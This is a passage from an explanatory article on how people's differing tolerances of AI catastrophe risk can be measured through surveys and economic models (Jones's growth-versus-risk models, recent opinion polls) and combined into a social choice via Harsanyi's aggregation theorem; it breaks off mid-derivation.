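# Combining people's different tolerance of AI catastrophe risk into one social choice

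## What is tolerance of AI catastrophe risk, and why does it differ between people?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up economic growth and medical research far beyond historical rates. Many of the people who build and study it also think it could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. A person's tolerance of AI catastrophe risk is the chance of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the benefits. People's tolerances differ, often for understandable reasons, such as their age, their wealth, and how much they would enjoy more wealth. But a society has only one pace of AI development at a time, and a catastrophe would affect everyone, however much risk they were willing to accept. Any decision about AI therefore combines many tolerances into one, even if nobody has thought about the rule for combining them. Economists and philosophers have proposed several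 rules, including adding up everyone's well-being, giving extra weight to the worse off, adding up what people would pay, taking a vote, and leaving the matter to markets. Different rules can expose the same people to very different amounts of risk, and explaining why requires a clear account of a single person's tolerance.

### The risk cutoff and belief

The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person, or a society, would still choose to go ahead with AI. A belief is the probability that a person assigns to catastrophe. Suppose two neighbours would both accept a risk of up to 5%, but one puts the actual risk at 1% and wants to go ahead, while the other puts it at 20% and wants to stop. They have the same tolerance but disagree about how likely catastrophe is. What people in the field call p(doom) is a belief, typically about the probability of human extinction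 within this century (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, *The Economics of p(doom)*). You can't tell from p(doom) alone whether someone wants to go ahead, because that also depends on their cutoff. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% and a cutoff of 30% would go ahead.

To calculate a cutoff, economists give each person a utility function, a formula that ranks possible outcomes by assigning each one a number (Korinek and Balwit 2022, *Aligned with Whom?*). When outcomes are uncertain, people in the standard theory compare options by expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

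Suppose a woman's present life has a utility of 6, life with twice her present consumption has a utility of 6.5, and death has a utility of 0. She can take a gamble that permanently doubles her consumption if it succeeds and kills her if it fails. With a 5% chance of death, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.95 × 6.5 = 6.175, which is more than 6, so she accepts. With a 10% chance, the expected utility is 5.85, so she refuses. Her cutoff is the chance of death p at which (1 − p) × 6.5 = 6, or about 7.7%.

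Doubling her consumption adds only half a unit, against the six units she stands to lose, because each extra dollar benefits her less than the one before. Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them with γ = 1 (called log utility), a quarter as much with γ = 2, and an eighth as much with γ = 3. The usual formula is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1, where c is consumption and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death. The woman in the gamble has a γ of 2. With the same 6 units today, her cutoff would be 10.4% if she had log utility and 5.9% if her γ were 3.

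These small differences grow with the prize. If the prize is fifty-five times her present consumption, the three cutoffs become 40%, 14% and 7.7%. Log utility rises without limit as consumption rises, but above γ = 1 utility has a ceiling, ū, which is 7 for the woman in the gamble and 6.5 for her more risk-averse counterpart. Because the counterpart's utility can't exceed 6.5, no quantity of goods can justify a risk of death above 1 − 6/6.5, which is the 7.7% cutoff above.

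Some attitudes do not fit this scheme. A person might refuse any added chance of extinction, whatever the reward. Such a person ranks policies by extinction risk and considers income only to break ties. These preferences are lexicographic, and Korinek and Balwit point out that no utility function can represent them.

A social welfare function is the counterpart of the utility function for a whole society. It ranks outcomes or policies based on individual well-being. The simplest one adds up everyone's utility. If all people are alike, the sum rises exactly when each person's utility rises, and society's cutoff is the same as everyone's. This no longer holds when people differ.

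### Jones's first model: how long to run the AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this framework to AI in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which sets out two models of a society of identical people. *American Economic Review: Insights* later published the article as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). The figures below come from the working paper.

In the simpler model, society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. This multiplies everyone's consumption by exp(gT), where g is the growth rate that the AI makes possible. Humanity survives with probability exp(−δT), where δ is the risk of extinction per year of use. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and each survivor's consumption then stays constant forever.

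Consider one more year of use. It brings a chance δ of losing everything that life is worth, u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Another year pays as long as the expected loss is smaller than the gain. Divide both by c × u′(c), and the condition becomes δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c). Society should therefore stop when

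v(c) = g/δ.

The number of people and the rate at which society discounts the future each cancel out, because each scales the loss and the gain by the same factor.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of the person's own consumption. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) derives it from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. That is about the American figure for a 40-year-old. Such a person may have 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Jones calculates that this high valuation implies a willingness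 to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per head. Applying the valuation to larger risks is an extrapolation, because choices about very small risks may be a poor guide to choices about a risk of 5% or 30%. Surveys provide a different kind of evidence by asking people for their cutoffs directly.

Jones assumes that the AI brings growth of 10% a year, five times the US average over the past 150 years, and a risk of 1% per year of use. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, where today's consumption is 1. Log c must therefore rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a total risk of 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. That takes 4.5 years, with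 a total risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, society stops after 2.4 years, when it is 27% richer, with a total risk of about 2%.

Jones calls the annual risk figures "completely made up", and the results depend heavily on them. At a risk of 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should not switch the AI on at all, whatever its γ. A log-utility society goes from 40 years of use to none when the annual risk doubles from 1% to 2%.

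These durations are ideal points, meaning the amount of AI use each person likes best, given its risk. An ideal point differs from the risk cutoff. Someone with log utility would most like to stop using AI after 40 years, at a total risk of 33%, but would accept a risk of up to 40% if the same 55-fold gain were a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### The second model: a one-time risk and longer lives

In the richer model, the choice is whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but adopting it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. Jones calculates the cutoff as one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. He repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves mortality, and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

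| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Discounting and mortality each reduce the weight of the future by 1% a year. When γ = 2, a life lived forever at the ceiling of 7 would therefore be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Consumption leaves people short of the ceiling by 1/c, which shrinks as c grows. The total discounted value of this shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with ordinary growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. Infinite consumption would remove the whole shortfall and bring welfare to 350, but the cutoff would rise only to 7.1%, because much of the consumption AI offers would have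 come anyway, somewhat later.

Extra years of life do not run into diminishing returns as extra goods do. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk, because both affect how long a person can expect to live. If AI halves mortality, the weight on the future falls by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, a life at the ceiling is worth 467 instead of 350, and the cutoff jumps to 29%. Even a person with no use for more money would accept a risk of up to 25% to exchange 50 discounted years of life for 67. This is why the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3, which are far from those for log utility in the first column, are all a little above 25% once mortality falls. These results rest on the bold assumption that life expectancy rises to 200 years.

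These cutoffs are for a society, but the same formula describes one person who discounts the future at 1% a year and faces a 1% annual risk of dying. The rows of the table can therefore also represent three kinds of people.

Jones's figures differ between sources. His October 2025 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give 33% for log utility, "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, and about 25% when mortality halves, whereas the working paper reports 4.9% for γ = 2. A summary for non-economists on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, describes a version of the second model in which society and individuals discount the future at different rates, a feature the working paper lacks. The model has therefore probably changed since 2023, and the exact percentages should be treated with caution. Both the working paper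 and the slides show the steep fall between γ = 1 and γ = 2 and the jump when lives get longer. Growiec and Prettner, who model several ways AI might take control from humans, find a similar divide. With what they regard as realistic risk aversion, their social planner may prefer to do without transformative AI if the risk of extinction cannot fall to zero, unless utility has no upper limit.

### Where the differences come from

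In these models, the clearest source of difference between people is risk aversion. Expected utility theory uses a single number, γ, for both how quickly additional goods lose value to a person and how much that person dislikes gambling with them, though one might want to separate the two. Either could vary with occupation. Jones suggests in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so more willing to take these gambles.

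Risk tolerance varies with income even among people with identical utility functions. For γ of 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption, so the rich value a year of life more relative to what they consume. Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, would be more willing to gamble on much higher living standards. In the earlier gamble that doubles consumption, with γ = 2, the cutoff is 17% for a person at half the average American consumption, 7.7% for a person at the average, and 2.4% for a person at three times the average. The effect is much weaker with log utility, where v rises only from 5.3 for the poorest of the three to 7.1 for the richest.

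The argument from income has two limits. It assumes that the growth reaches the poor, which the technology does not guarantee. The formula also gives absurd answers for very poor people. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so anyone poorer would count as no better off alive than dead and would accept any risk. Well before consumption falls that low, v drops below 1, which would mean that a person values a year of life at less than that year's consumption. Jones, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, says this makes little sense. Poorer people plausibly accept more risk, but the formula cannot be used to estimate how much more in the poorest countries.

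A person's remaining years can also affect their tolerance. In the first model they cancel out, because a longer life means both more to lose and more time to enjoy the gains. In the second model they do not cancel out. Suppose γ = 2 and an older person's annual risk of dying is 4%, which leaves 25 years on average. If AI brings only faster growth, this person's cutoff is 5.7%, only slightly above the 4.9% of someone who faces a 1% annual risk. If AI also halves mortality, the older person's cutoff is 44%, against 29% for the other, because a cure for the diseases of old age is worth most to people who would otherwise die of them soon.

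Caring more about future generations can lower or raise a person's tolerance of AI catastrophe risk. Jones reruns the singularity case with a lower discount rate, which gives the distant future more weight. For γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would also live longer.

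People with the same tastes can still differ because of their beliefs. If one thinks the annual risk is 2% and another thinks it is 1%, their ideal points may be quite different. The definition of the cutoff excludes beliefs about the risk of catastrophe, but beliefs about AI's benefits are harder to exclude. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer will report a higher cutoff than someone who expects only cheaper software, even if they have the same income, age and γ. Expectations about a world without AI also matter. When the forum post adds 2% annual growth outside the period of AI use to Jones's first model, the best period of use shrinks from 37 years to 15 in one case and falls to zero in another. People's cutoffs are therefore comparable only if they assume the same benefits from AI and the same future without it.

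### Two examples

To make rules for combining tolerances easier to compare, the two examples below hold AI's growth and risk fixed and let people differ in one respect at a time. Both use Jones's first model. AI gives 10% growth at a 1% risk of extinction per year of use, and everybody knows this. Everyone's consumption grows in the same proportion, so ten years of use multiplies it by 2.7. AI does not otherwise change mortality, and there is no growth without it. Death has a utility of zero, and average consumption today is set to 1.

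Example 1 has three groups of equal size and income but different risk aversion. Their utilities are 6 + log c for the group with γ = 1, 7 − 1/c for γ = 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3. At today's consumption of 1, all three groups have a utility of 6, and a small gain in consumption adds the same utility for each.

Example 2 has three equal groups with the same utility, 7 − 1/c, and different consumption: 0.5, 1 and 3.

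| Group | Value of a year of life today | Ideal point, in years of AI use | Total risk at the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, γ = 1 | 6 | 40 | 33% |
| Example 1, γ = 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| Example 1, γ = 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| Example 2, consumption 0.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% |
| Example 2, consumption 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| Example 2, consumption 3 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Both are illustrations. Real populations do not divide into three equal groups, and nobody has measured their tolerances well enough to fill in such a table.

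In Example 1, every group starts from a v of 6, so they all want some AI use as long as the annual risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%, and disagree only about when to stop. In Example 2, all three groups would like to stop at the same level of consumption, 1.57, but the poor group is far below that level and the rich group is already above it. The poor would switch the AI on at any annual risk below 4%, the middle group below 1.7%, and the rich only below 0.5%, so at a risk of 1% the groups disagree about whether to start at all.

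## How much AI risk do people say they would accept?

Evidence about the highest risk of AI catastrophe people would accept has to come mostly from surveys, because nobody makes everyday choices that trade a chance of human extinction against faster growth. Pollsters often ask whether people worry about AI or want it to slow down, but very rarely ask how much risk they would accept in exchange for particular benefits.

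### Ways to measure a cutoff

The most direct method is the standard gamble, which health economists use to measure how bad people think an illness is. An interviewer offers a choice between living with the illness and taking a treatment that either cures or kills, and raises the probability of death until the respondent refuses the treatment. For AI, the choice is between life without it and a gamble on it, and the respondent's cutoff is the probability of catastrophe at which they switch. The woman in the earlier gamble, whose cutoff was 7.7%, would accept at 7% and refuse at 8%. The method requires no further assumptions, but people must think hard about probabilities, and the first number they hear can bias their answers towards it.

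Researchers can use a choice experiment to estimate how much risk people would accept without asking them for a number. Respondents choose between two packages at a time. One might offer fast growth, ten more years of life and a 3% risk of catastrophe, and the other slower growth, no extra years and a 0.5% risk. A statistical model then uses many such choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. If five extra years of life just make up for one percentage point of risk, for example, 20 extra years would make up for a 4% risk. But this figure depends on the model. If the tenth percentage point of risk bothers people more than the first, a model that treats them alike will give the wrong estimate of the highest risk they would accept.

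In a willingness-to-pay question, researchers ask how much a person would pay at most to cut the risk, say from 2% to 1%. To turn the answer into a cutoff, they also need to know how much money AI's benefits are worth to that person. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid each percentage point of risk and values the benefits at $5,000 has a cutoff of 5%. But people can only offer money they have, so a poor person who is terrified of AI may offer less than a rich person who is slightly worried.

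The last method is to compare AI risk with a familiar risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Such comparisons are easy to grasp, but how much risk people tolerate in the familiar case depends on its circumstances. Airline passengers expect to arrive alive and could usually stay at home. A patient with a fatal disease might well accept an operation with a 10% chance of death, because the alternative is worse.

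### A complete question

Whatever the method, the answers mean little unless the question fixes the benefit, the date, who dies and what happens without AI. A standard gamble that does so might read:

> Imagine that all countries will decide together, on 1 January 2030, whether to use a powerful new AI system. The decision is final. If they use it and it works, everyone's income, including yours, doubles that year and stays at the new level for good. If they use it and it fails, everyone on Earth dies that year, without pain. If they do not use it, incomes stay as they are now. Unless the system fails, people live as long as they do today. Scientists agree that the chance of failure is 1 in 100. Please treat this figure as correct, even if you think the real one is higher or lower. Should the countries use the system?

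The interviewer would repeat the question with other chances of failure. Because the prize is the same as in the earlier gamble, the answers would also help measure risk aversion. The cutoffs for a γ of 1, 2 and 3 were close together in that gamble, so the interviewer would need to change the chance of failure in small steps. If the interviewer asked only about 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, people with γ = 2 and γ = 3 would both switch between 5% and 10%, and their answers would be the same. A 55-fold increase in income would spread the cutoffs out, but few people can imagine being 55 times richer.

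People's answers to this question also reflect both fear for their own lives and concern for family, strangers and people not yet born. Asking a second version, in which only the respondent would die, would help separate the two motives.

### The Australian survey

The University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) is the survey that comes closest to asking about a cutoff. The technical report on its 2025 round is dated November 2025. Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the main results from 933 Australians. The best-known finding is that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The article summarises the questions without quoting them, and it doesn't make clear whether respondents were thinking of today's chatbots or much more powerful future systems.

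Noetel says that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public's standard. He puts aviation's risk at one death per 30 million flights for a passenger and about 150 deaths a year, and he cites expert forecasters who estimate a 2% to 12% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The ratio makes more sense as a comparison of deaths per year than of probabilities, because dividing 2% by one in 30 million gives a ratio of 600,000 and compares a single flight with the rest of the century. Multiplying aviation's 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which matches the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day if each carries about 330 people. Over 75 years, that comes to 45 million expected deaths, which a 2% chance of catastrophe would produce if the average catastrophe killed about 2.25 billion people.

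If that reconstruction is right, the ratio depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill, as well as on what one counts as the risk of flying:

| What the 2% risk by 2100 is compared with | People killed in a catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of one flight | everyone | 600,000 |
| Aviation deaths worldwide per year | everyone (8 billion) | 14,000 |
| Aviation deaths worldwide per year | 2.25 billion | 4,000 |
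| One person's risk from four flights a year for 75 years | everyone | 2,000 |

Even the smallest of these ratios is large, so the experts' estimates far exceed aviation's record on any reasonable comparison. A more serious doubt is whether people meant that they would accept no more risk from AI than from flying. In the same survey, half said they would not accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of a flight, so anyone who held AI to aviation's standard should have refused. Yet if everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample asked for aviation-level safety and did not refuse the 1% risk, though some of them may have been unsure. When these people asked for aviation-level safety, they probably meant that AI should be very safe, and the question offered them nothing in return for more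 risk.

The question about climate change and longer lives is better evidence, because it states both a risk and a benefit. The people who refused a 1% risk were much more cautious than Jones's second model predicts. In that model, if life expectancy rises from 100 to 120 years, the highest acceptable risk is between 8% and 10% for a γ of 1, 2 or 3, even if solving climate change is worth nothing. They may have doubted the promised benefits, cared about humanity's survival apart from how long anyone lives, or objected to the trade on principle.

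SARA also asked about delaying advanced AI, and Noetel reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. In Jones's second model, whether people should accept a delay depends on which benefits they would miss in the meantime. If AI brings only faster growth, someone with γ = 2 should accept the ten-year delay and, by a small margin, the 50-year one, while someone with log utility should refuse even the ten-year one. If AI also halves mortality, people with γ = 2 or γ = 3 should narrowly refuse the ten-year delay too, since some of them would die waiting. Support for delay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether respondents were thinking of higher incomes or of cures.

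These two trades each test one or two levels of risk. No nationally representative survey seems to have raised the probability of extinction step by step to find the level at which each person's answer changes. The maximum tolerable risks in the economic literature, such as those of Growiec and Prettner, come from models of a benevolent planner, not from surveys.

### Polls on the pace of AI

Opinion polls have larger samples than SARA, but they ask about the speed of AI development or the conditions on it. The polling firm Bryson Gillette ran one of the most detailed, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The poll found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Sam Calabrese's *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*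 summarises an Australian survey that the Minderoo Foundation commissioned for the SafeAI campaign. Almost two-thirds of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. Both sponsors favour stronger rules, so there is reason to look closely at their questions.

Several news organisations and universities ran polls in September 2026, when extinction risk became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and, Axios reported, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Public First then polled six countries for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results, and the Ukrainian-language Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* gives the range across countries. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*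 reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of the month, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in early October.

| Source | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |
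| Calabrese | 20–28 January 2026, 2,010 Australian adults | Minimal or strict rules | 69% strict |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 US adults | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
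| Scripps News | Published 8 October 2026, US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

Support for stopping AI ranges from 30% to almost two-thirds. Some of this variation may reflect real changes of opinion over the year, but the answers each poll offered probably matter more. Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown, and many did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, so anyone who wanted a moderate slowdown had to choose one of those or say "don't know". Bryson Gillette asked about each approach separately, so people could support a pause and other approaches too.

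Of these questions, Public First's comes closest to a trade-off between risk and benefit. People chose between pausing AI development, on the grounds that AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, and continuing it, on the grounds that further development would bring significant benefits. According to Irtafax, 45% to 51% of people in each of the six countries chose a pause, and 31% to 40% chose to continue. But the question didn't include a probability of disaster or an amount of benefit, so people had to make their own assumptions about both.

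The other questions have the same problem, since someone may want to slow down because of a high estimate of the risk or a low cutoff. Support for conditions on development is no easier to convert into a cutoff. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development, but the result doesn't show how much slowing they would accept.

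### What distorts the answers

A better question would still face several known weaknesses of surveys. People tend to read tiny probabilities alike, so one in 30,000 and one in 30 million both sound like "almost never", although the first is a thousand times larger. The answer format can make this worse. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks for the likelihood of extinction on a slider that starts at zero and moves in steps of one percentage point. If researchers used the same slider to ask about acceptable risk, nobody could record an answer between zero and 1%, where the aviation standard and many cautious people's cutoffs lie. Offering ranges of probabilities creates other problems. At a Harvard event, half the audience put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40–60% or higher, while the median among AI researchers who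 typed in their own numbers was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the answer ranges as one likely cause of the gap, along with a self-selected audience and a change in the wording.

People are also insensitive to the number of deaths. The amount they say they would pay to save lives often rises far less than the number of lives. A respondent may therefore give the same cutoff for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and for one that kills everyone. To detect this, researchers can randomly split the sample in half and give each half a different death toll. If the answers match, respondents may think the two disasters are equally bad, but more likely they reacted to the word "catastrophe".

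Some answers are protests against the question itself. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% said that superhuman AI, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks, should never be developed. Some of them may have a cutoff of zero, and others may distrust whoever would be in charge. Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI safety. Researchers who study willingness to pay often ask people why they refused and leave out those who rejected the question. Doing the same here would raise the average cutoff, and it could also leave out people who sincerely think no reward justifies any added chance of extinction. Publishing the results both with and without the protest answers would be safer.

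Framing can affect people's answers even when the facts stay the same. Calabrese notes that a balanced approach was the most popular option in the SafeAI survey of Australians, and that 69% chose strict rules only after the survey removed the balanced option. Summaries can also slant the results. His article says that "most" Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but SafeAI's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) puts the figure at 46%.

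Questions that ask for support without forcing a choice also make it easy to agree with everything. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, and a larger share of the same group supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. A standard gamble avoids this problem because every yes means accepting a stated risk.

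The most damaging distortion in measuring people's tolerance of AI risk is that their answers also reflect how likely they think the risk is. Bryson Gillette asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason, and 23% said it was a bad one. Few of the 23% can have meant that extinction does not matter, but they may have thought it too unlikely to count. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In Public First's American sample, 40% of voters on the right wanted to continue AI development, against 28% on the left. The figures in The Blaze also show that 61% of voters on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% on the left, so part of the gap in support could come from belief alone rather than greater tolerance of risk.

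Telling respondents to assume a given risk helps only if they actually assume it. Someone who is sure the real risk is 20% may refuse a hypothetical 1% gamble because they do not believe the 1%. A survey should therefore ask separately what each person believes the risk is and check whether that belief predicts their answer to the hypothetical gamble. If it does, the reported cutoffs may partly reflect people's beliefs about the risk, not only their tolerance for it.

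### From answers to a distribution of cutoffs

Even if a survey overcame these problems and found a reliable cutoff for every respondent, combining the results would require care. If three people have cutoffs of 0%, 2% and 40%, the average is 14% and the median is 2%, and neither describes all three people. Researchers would need to publish the whole distribution, including the people who refuse any risk and those who would accept almost any.

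Combining people's tolerances also requires knowing the highest risk each person would accept for more than one size of benefit. In Example 1, doubling everyone's consumption takes about seven years of AI use, with a total risk of 6.7%. If that were the only offer, the groups with γ = 1 and γ = 2 would accept it and the group with γ = 3 would refuse. But the γ = 2 group would rather stop after 4.5 years, and a single yes-or-no answer cannot show that. Asking about gains of 25%, 50% and 100% would help show when each person would like to stop.

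Different rules for combining people's tolerances need different information. Predicting a vote on a single proposal requires only knowing how many people would accept its risk. Adding up utilities also requires a measure of how much each person stands to gain or lose, which a cutoff does not provide. Giving priority to the worse off requires knowing who they are. The survey should therefore record income, age and health with the cutoffs. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the most cautious people are also the richest, as Jones's model suggests.

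Finally, the sample has to match the population that bears the risk. An AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, but SARA covers only Australia, and the Public First poll covers the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Neither includes people in the poorest countries, who might gain most from faster growth.

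## Why might a society have to add up individual utilities?

The economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that, under a few modest-sounding conditions, a society has to use a weighted sum of individual utilities, rather than, for example, multiplying them or looking only at the person who is worst off. Utilitarians had recommended the sum since Jeremy Bentham, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that they had very little to say about why one should add rather than do something else.

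### The theorem

Take a fixed group of people and a set of possible outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, so adopting AI at a 5% risk of extinction is a lottery with a 95% chance of successful AI. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, and uses the same probabilities as everyone else.
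- Society respects the Pareto principle. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it too.

The conclusion is that society's utility for any outcome x is

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individual utilities, a₁ to aₙ are positive weights and b is a constant. If extinction has a utility of zero for each person and for society, b is zero as well. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, note that the sum already follows from a weaker principle, which asks only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is. The stronger principle is what allows all the weights to be positive.

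The Pareto principle applies here ex ante, to people's prospects before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. It is hard to reject, because if everyone wanted to adopt AI at a 1% risk and the government refused, it would not be obvious whose interests the government was serving. The requirement that society itself maximise expected utility is more controversial, and the economist Peter Diamond objected to it on grounds of fairness.

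### A proof with three outcomes

Imagine a society of two people who both consume the average amount today. The woman has log utility and the man has a γ of 2. If AI succeeds, it makes both of them 55 times richer. Their utilities, with his last figure rounded up from 6.98, are:

| | Extinction | Status quo | Successful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (γ = 1) | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Man (γ = 2) | 0 | 6 | 7 |
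| Society | 0 | 12 | 16 |

Her cutoff is 40% and his is 14%. The last row is for a society with an assumed cutoff of 25%. Its utilities must then be in the ratio 12 to 16, because 0.75 × 16 = 12. The choice of 12 is arbitrary and only sets the scale.

The first step is to find her weight, a, and his weight, m. To match society's utilities, the weights must satisfy 6a + 6m = 12 and 10a + 7m = 16, which gives a = 2/3 and m = 4/3. This society therefore counts a unit of his utility twice as much as a unit of hers. This doesn't prove anything yet, because two free weights can match almost any two numbers. We still have to prove that the same weights work for every other outcome.

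The second step adds a fourth outcome, in which AI pays off unevenly. She ends up 2.7 times richer, which gives her a utility of 7, and he loses a sixth of his consumption, which leaves him with 5.8. A lottery offers a 40% chance of successful AI, a 50% chance of the status quo and a 10% chance of extinction. Her expected utility from it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, and his is 0.4 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.8. Both are indifferent between the uneven outcome and the lottery, so by the Pareto principle society must be indifferent too. Society values the lottery at 0.4 × 16 + 0.5 × 12 = 12.4, so it must value the uneven outcome at 12.4 as well. This equals the weighted sum of their utilities, 2/3 × 7 + 4/3 × 5.8 = 12.4. The two figures always agree because averaging over outcomes and then adding over people gives the same result as adding first and then averaging.

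*Step 3* extends the argument to outcomes that no such lottery can match. If both people's consumption doubles without any risk, their utilities are 6.69 and 6.5, and no lottery over the three original outcomes gives them exactly that. But a 93.2% chance of the doubling and a 6.8% chance of extinction is worth as much to each of them as a 6% chance of successful AI and a 94% chance of the status quo. Society must again be indifferent between the two lotteries, which is only possible if it values the doubling at 13.13, the weighted sum of the two utilities. The same method works for any outcome, because each outcome is a point with two coordinates, her utility and his, and three reference points that do not lie on one line are enough to locate it. With more people there are more coordinates, so the proof needs more reference outcomes.

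*Step 4: check that the weights are positive.* Suppose society's cutoff were 45% instead of 25%. Her weight would then be about 2.6 and his −0.6. At a risk of 42%, both people would refuse the gamble but society would take it, which the Pareto principle forbids. The principle requires society's cutoff to lie between 14% and 40%, and the weights determine where.

Real governments will not satisfy the Pareto principle exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that the result still holds approximately when violations are small. If society never rates a unanimously favoured option more than ε below the alternative, society's utility lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum. In the example, an ε of 0.2 would put society's cutoff of 25% within about 1.3 percentage points of the cutoff that an exact weighted sum implies.

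### A yes-or-no choice

Suppose society must either adopt AI or do without it. Write Sᵢ for person i's utility in the status quo, Aᵢ for the same person's utility if AI succeeds, and pᵢ for the person's cutoff. With death at zero, the cutoff satisfies (1 − pᵢ)Aᵢ = Sᵢ. Society's cutoff p satisfies the same equation with weighted sums in place of the individual utilities:

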